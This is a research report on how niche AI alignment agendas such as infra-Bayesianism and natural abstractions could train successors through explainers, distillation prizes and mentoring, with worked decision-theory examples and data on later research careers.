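# Distillation, Textbooks and Apprenticeship as Ways to Create Successors for Niche Alignment Agendas

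## What would count as a successor to a niche alignment agenda?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment agenda is a research programme within that field, with its own problem statement, concepts and planned results. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists several dozen agendas of very unequal size. The reviewers estimated that more than 500 people work full-time on adjusting the outputs of existing models, and between one and ten on a theory of how minds form concepts, which the review covers under *Natural abstractions*. These estimates are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. A commenter speaking for one of the groups covered complained that three titles listed for it matched none of its real work.

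A niche agenda is one whose technical core only a handful of people understand well enough to extend. Often only the founders do, meaning the one or two people who started the agenda and still set its direction. This is probably partly because such work begins with someone spending several years developing a vocabulary, largely in forum posts, for problems that few university courses cover. Newcomers must learn the vocabulary before they can add anything, and the person who could best teach it is busy extending it. Vanessa Kosoy, who founded one of these agendas, told the interviewer Will Petillo that theory had fallen behind experiment in alignment, and that the main bottleneck was the number of people working on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which funded some of the earliest work of this kind, has turned towards outreach and policy.

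If the founder of a niche alignment agenda moves on, the work may stop. A successor is a researcher who could keep it going and train others in it.

### The agendas used as cases

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents built from statistical and computational learning theory. One part of it is infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematics wiki nLab, on its *infra-Bayesianism* page, attributes to Kosoy and Alex Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads probability over hypotheses, and its best guarantees require the true environment to be among them. That requirement fails when the environment contains the agent itself, or other agents who predict its behaviour. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes the environment only partially, in the simplest case as a set of probability distributions. The agent takes the action with the highest worst-case expected reward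 over that set. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a class of repeated-choice problems where a learner can do this in polynomial time. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for them.

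John Wentworth's agenda starts from the hypothesis that many different minds, human or artificial, learn to use similar abstractions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, any one of several well-separated chunks is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the chunks give no further information about each other. The paper proves that a variable with both properties can be translated into the concepts of any agent that makes the same predictions and whose own concepts explain how the chunks are related. Without further assumptions, no other variable has that guarantee. The other half of the agenda consists of selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent that evolution, markets or machine-learning training tend to favour.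 *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, covers both halves as parts of one plan for understanding agency.

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to cover deep neural networks, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). The research organisation Timaeus launched with this theory as its first line of work, and in its review of 2024 it gave its aim as understanding how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour. Singular learning theory is the largest of the four cases. The review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* entry, which is somewhat broader than singular learning theory, lists an estimated 10 to 50 full-time workers. By headcount the theory may no longer be niche, which makes it a useful comparison.

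Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets are a way of inferring what came before what. Judea Pearl's standard method for drawing causal conclusions from data starts with a given list of variables, whereas *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with a bare set of possible outcomes and considers the ways of writing it as a product of factors. For instance, four outcomes can be written as two coin flips in three ways. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value, and one variable precedes another if its history is contained in the other's. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts the theory to describe systems at several levels of detail at once.

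### Five ways to pass an agenda on

Text is the cheapest mechanism. Distillation means rewriting existing research so that others can follow it (unrelated to the machine-learning term for training one model on another's outputs). It produces textbooks and series of linked posts, called explainer sequences, that teach an agenda step by step. Prizes pay for such texts, or for solutions to open problems, once the work is done. Courses add a timetable, a teacher and other students. In a mentored stream, a group of programme fellows works for weeks or months under one mentor on that mentor's agenda. Apprenticeship is long one-to-one work with an experienced researcher, and it often leads to joint papers.

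The mechanisms differ in cost per person, in how much tacit knowledge (know-how that practitioners use but have not written down) they can convey, and in the results they aim for. An explainer that gives a thousand people a fair grasp of infra-Bayesianism has succeeded as an explainer even if none of them ever proves a theorem. Judging the mechanisms by a single standard therefore requires first defining a scale of outcomes.

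### Five levels of outcome

| Level | What the person can do | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Follow the agenda's main texts | Solves its exercises, or discusses a technical point correctly in public |
| Explainer | Teach its content | Publishes an account that people working on the agenda accept as accurate |
| Contributor | Add to it with guidance | Publishes a new theorem, experiment or implementation that uses the agenda's concepts |
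| Intellectually independent researcher | Choose problems and solve them without the founder | New results in the agenda, without the founder as coauthor, still appear two years after training |
| Successor | Keep the agenda going and train others | Passes the test for independence, and someone they trained has become a contributor |

Readers are the hardest to count because most leave no public trace. Explainers are easy to find. For example, *Understanding Selection Theorems* explains one part of Wentworth's agenda and is by another writer. The levels can overlap, though. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* was written by three people to summarise the same agenda, but it also gives formal proofs for several of the agenda's results and criticises its progress and methods, which goes some way towards contribution.

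The most important distinction is between a contributor and an independent researcher, and a paper from May 2026 is a borderline case. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent for a simple class of decision problems. They stored an infinite object in finite form by keeping only the corner points of each set of evaluators, as one stores a polygon by its vertices. Their agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners in an environment where no probabilities were available. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is a coauthor, but fourteen of the fifteen authors were participants in a mentored stream at SPAR, a research training programme, and the fifteenth, Paul Rapoport, was their mentor. The paper shows that the participants can contribute with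 a mentor at hand, but only later work can show whether any of them would choose the next problem alone.

No test of a successor is fully satisfactory, because the definition depends on what would happen if the founder left, and most founders have not left. Whether a candidate has trained a contributor can serve as a proxy. Rapoport's stream is at least evidence that someone outside the founding pair can teach infra-Bayesianism to people who then produce results with it.

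### Where to put the threshold

The two-year rule is meant to exclude work that began during the training, such as a paper drafted in a programme and published a year later. A shorter wait would suit forum posts, which writers publish the day they finish them. AI also moves fast enough that a capable person may have good reasons to change subject within two years.

The number of successors depends heavily on the definition. In three of the papers already described (Kosoy and Pathak, Garrabrant and colleagues, and Aryal and colleagues), 21 people other than a founder have published a new result. If the result must not have the founder as a coauthor, the six who wrote with Kosoy or Garrabrant drop out, leaving the fifteen on the SPAR paper. If such a result must also come two years after training, these papers don't show that anyone qualifies. The SPAR participants cannot meet that test before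 2028. More generally, anyone who finished training after December 2024 cannot yet be judged by it, and a fair count leaves them out of the total as well as out of the successes.

A stricter rule could require several papers, or evidence that the person chose the problem. This would catch cases where a founder suggests the question and checks the proof but declines to be listed as an author. However, outsiders rarely have the information needed to apply such a rule.

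The *Natural abstractions* entry lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, among the agenda's outputs. Wentworth and Lorell cite the paper as evidence that neural networks converge on common internal representations. That makes it relevant to the agenda, but it doesn't make Huh a successor to Wentworth. This is why a successor's new work must use the agenda's own concepts.

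### Two meanings of "independent"

In alignment circles, "independent researcher" usually means someone who lives on grants and has no employer, and alumni surveys of training programmes record independence in that sense. The term has little to do with who chooses the problems, since someone on a grant may be carrying out the founder's list of tasks and a salaried employee may be setting the agenda's direction. Petillo introduces Kosoy as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, but she would be just as much the founder of her agenda on a university salary. One coauthor of a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues also gives "Independent" as an affiliation, although the paper was written with the founder.

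Research on scientific careers offers a way to measure the intellectual kind. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, built a score from four numbers that compare a researcher with a former PhD supervisor:

- I₁ is the supervisor's eigenvector centrality in the researcher's network of coauthors. It is high when the supervisor has ties to the best-connected people there.
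- I₂ is the supervisor's clustering coefficient, which is high when the supervisor belongs to one clique within a wider network.
- I₃ is the share of the researcher's papers that do not have the supervisor as coauthor.
- I₄ is the share of the researcher's topics in which the supervisor is not active. A computer groups papers into topics by the overlap in their reference lists.

The score is

RII = [(1 − I₁) + I₂ + I₃ + 2 × I₄] / 4

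Van den Besselaar and Sandström tried the independence measure on four scientists, whose scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.89. The two who scored highest became full professors and the other two left for industry, although the work of the two who left had been cited more. Four cases are too few to prove much, and they present the exercise as a proof of concept.

One of the four researchers had published a quarter of their papers without either supervisor, yet had no topic of their own. That person would still have met the European Research Council's criterion, which treats one or a few papers without the supervisor as a sign of independence. The SPAR paper is a similar warning that one publication without the founder is a weak signal.

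The score itself works badly for a niche alignment agenda. It needs papers with reference lists in a citation database, and much of this work consists of forum posts that link to other posts. Some trials have used Google Scholar data instead of the usual databases, so that obstacle is not absolute. The size and authorship of the sample are a worse problem. Van den Besselaar and Sandström warn that topic clustering breaks down on small sets of papers, and that the network measures fail where people mostly publish alone.

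Another problem is that I₄ is higher for researchers who leave their supervisor's topics, whereas a successor has to stay on them. Somebody who spent ten years proving new infra-Bayesian theorems without Kosoy could score zero on I₄, which would cap their overall score at 0.75. The two-year test is cruder, but it does measure whether someone continues the agenda.

### Selection, missing totals and double credit

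A funder with a correct count of successors still doesn't know what produced them. Good programmes choose people who would probably have done well anyway, so part of their apparent success is a selection effect, which comes from whom they admitted rather than what they taught. Kosoy is an example. By her account to Petillo, she had a mathematics degree and a long career in algorithm engineering, read MIRI's work, and began posting her own ideas on the forum LessWrong before she was invited to workshops and then funded by MIRI. A list of workshop alumni who founded agendas could truthfully include her, but she was already doing the research when she was invited. The funding, however, did give her more time for it. The best check on selection is to compare the people a programme admitted with applicants it narrowly rejected, or to admit at random among the near-ties.

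Counts of successors can also mislead when we don't know how many people started. Two independent researchers would be a remarkable result from a stream of ten, but might be no more than chance among four hundred course graduates. Nobody knows how many people seriously read explainers, so a story about one reader who became a researcher doesn't give us a success rate. When someone has no public work, the honest entry is "unknown", because people do unpublished work inside companies and theorists sometimes withhold results on purpose. In the same interview, Kosoy declined to speculate about what would make AI more powerful because she did not want the information in circulation.

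Double credit arises when several organisations count the same person. Magdalena Wache appears on the factored space paper under both MIRI and PIBBSS, an organisation that runs research fellowships, and the SPAR participants credit both SPAR and another organisation, Kairos, for funding and logistics. Each organisation could fairly list the work in its annual report, but adding the reports together would count one researcher twice. Counting each person once, by name, and recording, in order, every mechanism they passed through avoids this problem. For example, someone who read an explainer, won a prize, joined a stream and then wrote papers with the founder would count as one success with four possible causes.

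## Do explainer sequences and textbooks turn readers into researchers?

The best-known general case for written explanation is *Research Debt* (2017), an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, two editors of the machine-learning journal Distill. They compared badly explained research to the messy code that programmers call technical debt. A researcher who publishes an idea without explaining it well saves some effort, but every later reader then has to work out what the researcher could have explained once, so the total wasted effort grows with the audience.

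That argument is weaker for a niche agenda, which may have a dozen serious readers. In April 2022 John Wentworth, the founder of the natural abstractions agenda, gave a reason that applies even then: writing takes up the founder's time. He thought that many technical alignment researchers wrote badly, and that the work of writing made even the good writers publish more slowly. He had recently formalised the idea that an abstraction is information repeated in many parts of a system. Once he had the rough mathematics, he took about two months to explain it in a post, and he still didn't think much of the explanation.

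Wentworth wanted people to take up distilling as a job, either independently or as an adjunct to a researcher or team. An independent distiller picks existing research and explains it, which anyone can start doing tomorrow. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, although Wentworth had a more technical audience in mind. An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or team and writes up their ideas, so the hard part is finding someone to work with. His example was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed that Xu had done so to move into technical research and expected many others to take the same path, so his proposal was partly a theory of how to train researchers.

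Some of the replies supported the theory. One researcher pointed out that distilling and original research both consist largely of working on something confusing until it makes sense. Someone preparing to teach a result may also discover that it is wrong, which is a research finding. The same researcher had spent most of the previous five months on explanatory writing, and suspected they had learned more from it than any reader would. If that is typical, people learn more from writing explainers than from reading them.

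By the time of a later, less encouraging comment, distillation had become fashionable, with contests and a place in the curriculum of SERI MATS, a mentored research programme now known as MATS. The commenter found many of the resulting posts mediocre because most of their writers were still learning. Writing distillations was a reasonable way to learn, but it made the good ones harder to find and did not automatically produce specialists in distilling.

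Infra-Bayesianism is a good case for checking these claims, since probably no other niche agenda has attracted as many explainers.

### The theory in two small examples

Brittany Gelb, a mathematician, uses a betting game in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of a longer introduction. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. An excellent predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. The player may bet yes, bet no or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

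Bob is an ordinary Bayesian with a single probability distribution, and he thinks he has a 50% chance of answering whichever question he gets correctly. He expects to make 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 a round, so he bets. But Omega knows how Bob will answer each question, and asks one he will get wrong if there is one. If the two answers are independent, Bob would be right on both only a quarter of the time, so he actually averages 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

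Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. She also thinks the answers are coin tosses, but she has no opinion about how Omega chooses, so her hypothesis is the set of all distributions consistent with her beliefs. She calculates each action's expected loss under every distribution in the set and judges the action by the highest one. The table shows two of the distributions.

| Action | Expected loss if Omega chooses at random | Expected loss if Omega looks for a mistake | Worst expected loss |
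|---|---|---|---|
| Bet yes on either question | −$0.05 (a gain) | $0.475 | $0.475 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Every other way of betting also has a positive worst-case loss, so Ingrid declines and Omega cannot take her money.

This arithmetic is no longer enough when the agent observes something and has to update its beliefs. Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) illustrate the problem with a fair coin in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which one. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

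| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads was equally likely in both environments, so an agent that updates each of them separately learns nothing about which one it is in. Either word would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the worst case is 0 whichever word it says, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

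Appel and Kosoy solve this by recording the reward each environment would have given if the coin had landed tails. Under the plan, that branch contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. They also leave the probability of heads at 0.5 instead of scaling it up to 1. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5, and the agent says "tails" as it had planned.

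So the full theory replaces sets of probability distributions with sets of pairs, each consisting of a measure that need not add up to 1 and a number for the branches of history that didn't happen. Handling these sets requires topology and functional analysis, because an agent that acts indefinitely has infinitely many possible histories.

Predictors like Omega require more machinery. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. Appel and Kosoy represent an accurate predictor by letting the environment guess the agent's policy and giving the agent infinite reward if the guess is wrong. An agent that prepares for the worst case will never count on a wrong guess. They call this the Nirvana trick and acknowledge that it needs a repair to fully work. A reader who understands Ingrid's decision understands the motivation for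 the theory but is still far from being able to prove anything in it.

### The explainers, from 2020 to 2025

The original sequence began as a distillation. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, thought that some scattered posts by Kosoy on an earlier idea deserved a short summary. The mathematics of that idea turned out not to work, but Kosoy found a more general theory that did, and after five months they had a series of long technical posts. They warned readers that each new concept depended on the earlier ones, and invited people with the necessary mathematical background to a group reading on Discord. This is a very strong example of explanation turning into research, although Appel was working with Kosoy, the founder, throughout.

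A forum user called adamShimi published the first outside guide, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, in January 2021 for people who wanted to read the sequence but kept getting lost. It simplifies the material mainly by assuming finitely many outcomes, so that a measure becomes a point in ordinary space and the reader needs linear algebra instead of functional analysis. adamShimi recommended anything from a quick read to a whole afternoon, and was unsure of having understood all the proofs.

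In March 2021 Kosoy explained the theory to an outsider in an interview on AXRP. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, credited the episode with making the sequence clear enough to summarise. Another reader recalled it as probably the first thing on the subject that hadn't been off-putting. This reader and the newsletter's writer had both already tried the posts, which may be partly why the interview worked for them. The format may also have helped, since an interviewer can stop a speaker who skips a step.

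By 2022 the founders' colleagues saw the writing as an obstacle to the research. Abram Demski's *Job Offering* advertised for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism, because several people had "bounced off" the existing posts and he suspected that nearly everyone did. Demski, a MIRI researcher who knew the surrounding field well, had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but still could not confidently use the theory in his own research. The job required full command of the mathematics and good judgement about exposition. It would probably involve writing new introductions from the ground up and helping with a textbook.

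The discussion under the advertisement also suggests that the existing texts didn't make clear how much of the theory was already familiar. One of the theory's originators wrote there that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and that the main novelty was combining such beliefs with reinforcement learning theory. An economist or statistician who knew that could have skipped some of the hardest pages. Other commenters wanted an FAQ, a wiki or a self-contained article of five to fifteen pages. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, and was told "Yes" without further detail.

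Appel was meanwhile working on what a later comment on the sequence describes as a "living textbook", meant to explain everything from scratch and be continually updated with new findings. When someone putting together a curriculum asked to see it, Appel instead recommended a set of exercises that were not yet public. Appel wanted feedback on their difficulty before releasing them, but only people willing to work through them all could provide it. The textbook does not seem to have been published.

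*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Appel, Parker and Garrod, 2022) leads the reader through inventing the basics of infra-Bayesian theory, up to a theorem that connects two ways of describing a belief. One is a set from which the agent takes the worst case. The other is a rule that scores every possible payoff function and satisfies a few conditions, such as never giving a lower score when all the payoffs go up. Appel promised to publish further exercise sheets, in rough form if necessary, but there seems to be no public second part.

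Jack Parker and Connall Garrod had polished the sheet during a summer fellowship where Appel mentored them. In September 2022 they also released an eight-part video series for beginners. The first four videos cover background so that viewers would never have to look something up, and Kosoy checked the last four for accuracy.

*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* was pitched at the level of high-school mathematics. Its author imagined looking for a phone in a dark room, with two rival guesses about where it was, and applied the update rule to both guesses when a light blinked. Without the record of unrealised branches, the result is close to ordinary Bayesian updating, but with it, the guess that had predicted the light badly can gain weight. The author showed this in pictures but admitted that, after at least two readings, they still didn't follow Appel and Kosoy's reasons for it, which the coin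 example is meant to explain. The post ends with the author wanting to understand the Nirvana trick but moving on to other things.

Most early explainers either explained the motivation with very little mathematics or tried to cover a large part of the formal theory. There was little in between for readers who had finished the first kind and wanted to attempt the second. A later writer produced a 28-page account in new notation for people who already knew topology, linear algebra and some measure theory. Readers still asked for a one-page summary, and one commenter had given up on so many presentations that they wondered if they were the only one.

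Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, whose second and third parts came out in May and August 2025, fills much of that gap by reordering the material. After the betting game, Gelb teaches standard reinforcement learning, then repeats it with closed, convex sets of ordinary probability distributions. The fourth part extends this to decision processes in which the agent knows only a set of possible next steps. Only the fifth part covers the more general objects, along with Newcomb's problem and its relatives. Appel and Kosoy now advise newcomers to start with Gelb's work rather than their own sequence, whose notation they describe as obsolete. Gelb writes that MIRI commissioned the work and that it later continued at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. That fits Demski's advertisement, but no public source confirms that Gelb was the person hired.

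Kosoy wrote for newcomers too. One reason, she said in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), was that she kept having to explain in private conversations how the technical results fitted into the wider plan. Growing demand also led her to publish a *Learning theoretic agenda reading list*, which she went on using with the people she mentored at MATS. Texts like these can be worthwhile even if they train nobody on their own, because they let a founder spend mentoring time on harder questions.

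### What the writers did next

If writing an explainer is the best way to learn an agenda, the people who write explainers should be the readers most likely to produce new results.

| Explainer | Intended reader | New infra-Bayesian results by its author afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) | Someone about to read the original sequence | None known in public |
| *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) | Anyone with high-school mathematics | None known in public |
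| Appel and colleagues' exercises (2022) | People who want to prove things themselves | None known in public from Parker or Garrod; Appel was already an originator of the theory |
| Parker and Garrod's videos (2022) | Beginners, and learners preparing for the technical texts | As above |
| The 28-page account | Readers with some university mathematics | None known in public |
| *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) | Mathematically able newcomers | Too early to judge |

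"None known" does not mean that these people tried to contribute new results and failed. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* came from someone who wanted to satisfy a curiosity and then stop. Parker's only Alignment Forum post is the exercise sheet. The sample is also very small. Even if one in ten people who write explainers went on to contribute new results, a group of five would include no contributors about 59% of the time.

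The final part of Gelb's sequence is harder to classify, because it states a theorem about when an agent that is optimal in the infra-Bayesian model also does as well as possible in Newcomb-like problems, and Gelb published separate proofs for it. It isn't obvious from the outside how much of this is new and how much is a clearer version of Kosoy's earlier work. Even if some of it is new, Gelb had Kosoy's comments and mathematical suggestions, so it would show that Gelb contributed but not that Gelb could work independently. Gelb's web page from about 2023 lists research on topological data analysis and machine learning, and the hope of eventually doing mathematics that makes AI safer, but it is too old to show what came of that hope.

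Gelb's background, described on the same page, may explain why the sequence is good. Gelb had been the lead writing tutor at an undergraduate college and had helped students through projects on measure theory, so MIRI funded someone who already had the writing and mathematical skills the job needed. The commission probably just paid for the time to apply them to infra-Bayesianism. The arrangement is close to Wentworth's adjunct role, whereas most of the earlier explainers were volunteers or fellows on a short programme.

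People who did add to the theory mostly took other routes. A forum member called Yegreg has written about infra-Bayesian logic and about quantum mechanics in an infra-Bayesian setting, and an earlier post on quantum logic came out of a research sprint at SERI MATS. The SPAR participants who built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent had a mentor. They may well have used some of these explainers, and perhaps needed them, but they also had other support.

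### How many people understood it?

In February 2023, a mathematician finishing three and a half months in Kosoy's stream at SERI MATS reported that Kosoy had said only three people in the world fully understood the original sequence. The figure is second-hand, and when a reader asked who the third person was, the only answer was a tentative guess. After three months of reading and thinking about the theory, the mathematician did not feel close to understanding it in detail, and advised newcomers to try the underlying problems in their own way before starting on the posts.

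There does not seem to be a later count. The closest thing is Kosoy's appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, which sought money to hire a third researcher at CORAL and raised nothing. That is some evidence of the group's size but little evidence of the number of readers. The original figure is also a poor guide to the present, since a newcomer who learns the theory from Gelb doesn't need to master the old notation. More people could come to understand infra-Bayesianism even if only three ever fully understand the sequence.

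There is better evidence at the lower levels. Under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, one person linked to a full set of solutions and another posted working for most of the sheet, so at least two strangers passed the test for a reader. Gelb's first part also drew a serious technical objection. Gelb argues that an agent can't contain a perfect model of a world more complex than itself, and a commenter doubted that learning always requires one. In the commenter's example, an agent must work out which of two rules is being used to label networks. One rule gives the size of the largest group of nodes that are all connected to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Neither is feasible to compute for large networks in general, but the agent can tell them apart by asking about a network of n nodes that are all connected to each other, since the first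 rule gives n and the second gives 1. A reply accepted the example but argued that such cases are contrived, and that no realistic set of hypotheses would include an exact description of the universe. An explainer that leads a stranger to a good objection has succeeded as an explainer, although the stranger is still some way from producing a new result.

People who study alone mostly lack someone to check their proofs or notice their misunderstandings. AI models can now do much of this, which might make exercises and textbooks more effective than they were in 2022. But nobody seems to have published a study of people using AI models to learn a niche alignment agenda, so it is unknown whether this changes how many readers become researchers.

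### The cost of an explainer

Someone who distilled one of Wentworth's posts recorded spending about three days on it, only two or three hours of which went on understanding the mathematics. It also took about two hours of Wentworth's time. The distiller was not happy with the result. Since Wentworth already wrote better than most alignment researchers, the distiller thought explaining other people's work would be more useful, and suspected that the most valuable distillations would come from asking researchers about things they had been too busy to write down.

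Infra-Bayesianism took far more work to explain. Parker, Garrod and their collaborators spent about 400 hours between them learning the theory and another 320 making the videos, so learning took more than half of the total time, compared with about a tenth for Wentworth's post. The same problem has arisen elsewhere. The organiser of a 2025 training programme found that writing introductory guides to several research tracks was much harder than expected, because the writers first had to learn the mathematics themselves, and this delayed the start of the programme.

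Whether such an effort is worthwhile depends on how many people go on to study the agenda seriously. If the videos save each of those people 50 hours, it would take 15 people to offset the 720 hours. Kosoy reportedly estimated that three people had fully understood the original sequence.

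## Have distillation prizes produced researchers?

A prize shifts most of the effort of learning an agenda onto the entrants. The organiser pays only for the best explanations, gets the rest free and finds out who is good at writing them. Wentworth's call for distillers led a student group to offer such a prize within weeks.

### The student contest of 2022

In *Calling for Student Submissions*, the effective altruism group EA UC Berkeley invited anyone enrolled at a university to enter an AI Safety Distillation Contest. The organiser hoped to recruit computer science students who had never heard of alignment, involve those who had, and possibly get some useful distillations. The organiser declined a request to open the contest to people outside universities because it was meant to build up university groups. Although the contest wasn't set up to train successors, it left unusually good records.

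Entrants picked a text that needed explaining and wrote a clearer version with a new example or application. They could also propose their own solution to the problem discussed in the text. The suggested texts included some of Wentworth's posts but nothing on infra-Bayesianism, which a commenter recommended adding.

Five judges, all working in alignment, scored the entries, with two judges per entry. They marked depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, and gave an overall rating out of ten. They could also add unlimited points for an "X-factor" that the rubric missed. The organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries were above average with both judges. The organiser ranked their adjusted scores, added each entry's two ranks and gave the top prizes to the lowest totals.

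This method corrects for harsh judges but not for a judge who got a weak batch, and each judge read only about 19 entries. A commenter had raised a more serious worry in advance, that a distillation can read well and still contain subtle mistakes only a specialist would notice. The five judges were probably not all specialists in what they read.

| Stage | Number | Compared with interest forms |
|---|---|---|
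| Interest forms | 165 | 100% |
| Distinct entries, from 26 universities | 48 | 29% |
| Cash prizes | 17 | 10% |
| Prizes of $500 or more | 8 | 5% |
| Winners of those eight who have since published AI safety research | At least 3 | 2% |

The percentages are approximate because people could enter without filling in the interest form, and could enter more than once. About one entry in three won money, so winning was fairly easy for those who finished. Most of the drop-off came earlier, between expressing interest and submitting an entry.

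The prizes came to $9,000: $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, six of $500 and nine of $250. The organiser estimated spending 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and thought other people had spent about 70 more. That is roughly $190 in prizes and three hours of their time per entry. The entrants probably spent much more time than that. If each entry took three days, as the volunteer distillation of Wentworth's post did, the students spent 144 days in total.

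### Where the winners went

Adam Khoja, then at UC Berkeley, won first prize for *Understanding Selection Theorems*. Khoja later did safety research, coauthoring *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), which found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general capabilities. But Khoja has no known publication extending selection theorems.

Gabriel Wu of Harvard won second prize for explaining a machine-learning paper about small changes that make a classifier mislabel almost any image. That topic was not a niche alignment agenda, but Wu later contributed to one with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), written with Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group.

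Callum McDougall of Cambridge, who won $500, had already published an explainer of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis in December 2021, months before the contest. He then went into interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, instead of working on natural abstraction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail one component of a small language model.

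The other $500 winners were Jasper Day, Harrison Gietz, Sasha Sato, Chinmay Deshpande and Yash Dave. What they went on to do is unknown.

After the contest, the organiser asked Wentworth for feedback, and he said Khoja seemed to be at about the right level for SERI MATS. The organiser concluded that the contest could, to some degree, identify people with a talent for safety research. One favourable opinion of one winner is weak support for that, since Wentworth might have thought the same of several losers. A better test would have been to show him a few winning and losing entries without saying which was which. The winners' later careers are stronger evidence. Three of the top eight have published safety research, which is a high proportion for a student competition, although nobody seems to have followed up the people who lost.

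A contest can also find able people without training them. Students who could explain selection theorems well in a few days must have arrived with most of the mathematics. The best evidence that the contest found anyone new comes from Berkeley, where most of the five entries were from people with no previous contact with the group. One of them won $500. A couple of the newcomers joined reading groups or came to socials, and people running events asked the organiser for the winners' details. Such introductions can matter a lot to a student, but they don't teach the student how to do research.

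There is no sign that the contest kept people in an agenda. Khoja, the only one of the three known to have won for explaining a niche agenda, did not visibly continue with it. This is not surprising, because the prize came with no mentor and no further problem to work on. A student who wanted to continue had to find a programme or an employer, and these have their own agendas.

### Paying for new ideas instead

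The AI Alignment Prize ran from November 2017 to the end of 2018 and rewarded original work. According to LessWrong, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and made 6, 5, 2 and 4 awards. The organisers raised the first round's total prize money from a planned $5,000 to $15,000 because the entries were so good (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, *Announcement*, 2018). Four of that round's six winners worked at MIRI or the Foundational Research Institute.

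Two of the winners founded agendas that this report uses as cases. Kosoy won in each of the first three rounds, and Garrabrant won in at least two. The founder of a niche agenda usually does the best work on it, so a prize for the best work will tend to go to the founder.

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize in January 2019 (*Announcement*), a commenter observed that no winner seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment, and that the winners either worked on it already or had financial support that left them free to do so. Alex Turner, one of the winners, replied that he had been doing coursework and research on designing molecules, and had spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on a way to stop AI systems causing unwanted side effects. But Turner had developed the idea for an application to CHAI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley, so the prize did not start that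 career either. When Turner won again in the fourth round, CHAI (2019) described the winner as a former intern.

Another commenter thought the prize had failed because it paid for work that would have happened anyway. The best reply was that any prize has to begin this way. If a few people produce most of the good research, they will win the early rounds, and others will put in months of preparation only once they believe the money will still be there when they finish. That could easily take more than a year, and the prize closed after about a year, so it never tested this theory. Still, the fall from 40 entries to 10 was a discouraging sign. One entrant suggested that newcomers had given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were.

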